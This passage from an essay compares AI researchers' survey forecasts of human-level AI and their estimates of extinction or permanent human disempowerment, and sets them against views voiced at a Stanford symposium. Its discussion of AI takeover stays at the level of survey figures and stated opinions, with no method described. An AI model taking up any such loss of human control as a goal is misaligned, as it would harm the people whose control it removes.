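By this measure, the profession has ended up close to Moravec, who gave about 2040 when he spoke at Stanford. But other respondents were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 2098, almost exactly the year in the symposium's title and close to Holland's view. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the two answers are inconsistent, and the people who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The dates clearly depend heavily on how the question is worded, and people who quote only the earlier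 one make the profession sound more certain than it is.

Portfolio also reports how likely researchers thought future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was about 18 percent. Just over half of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question put the chance at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. The question combines Joy's fear of extinction with Kaczynski's picture of people who survive but no longer control anything, so the answers don't show which of these the researchers had in mind.

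These figures are respondents' judgements, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey probably also included too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of those researchers are even more worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and recruited many from safety teams, so the interviews are no guide to average opinion.

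Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Joy had set himself a similar condition in *Wired*. But a researcher who applies such a rule has to judge the effect of his own work, and his salary and career depend on the answer.

People often feel both hope and fear. The clearest example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, in which 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from such machines more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent, or about a third of everyone who answered, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Kurzweil likewise expected humanity to come through but put the odds at only "better than even".

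Opinion on what to do has also changed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Slowing is a much weaker remedy than relinquishment, and someone can favour it and still hope to see the machines eventually. Even so, among the other computer scientists at Stanford, Joy had almost no support for any kind of halt, apart from Koza's apparent sympathy.
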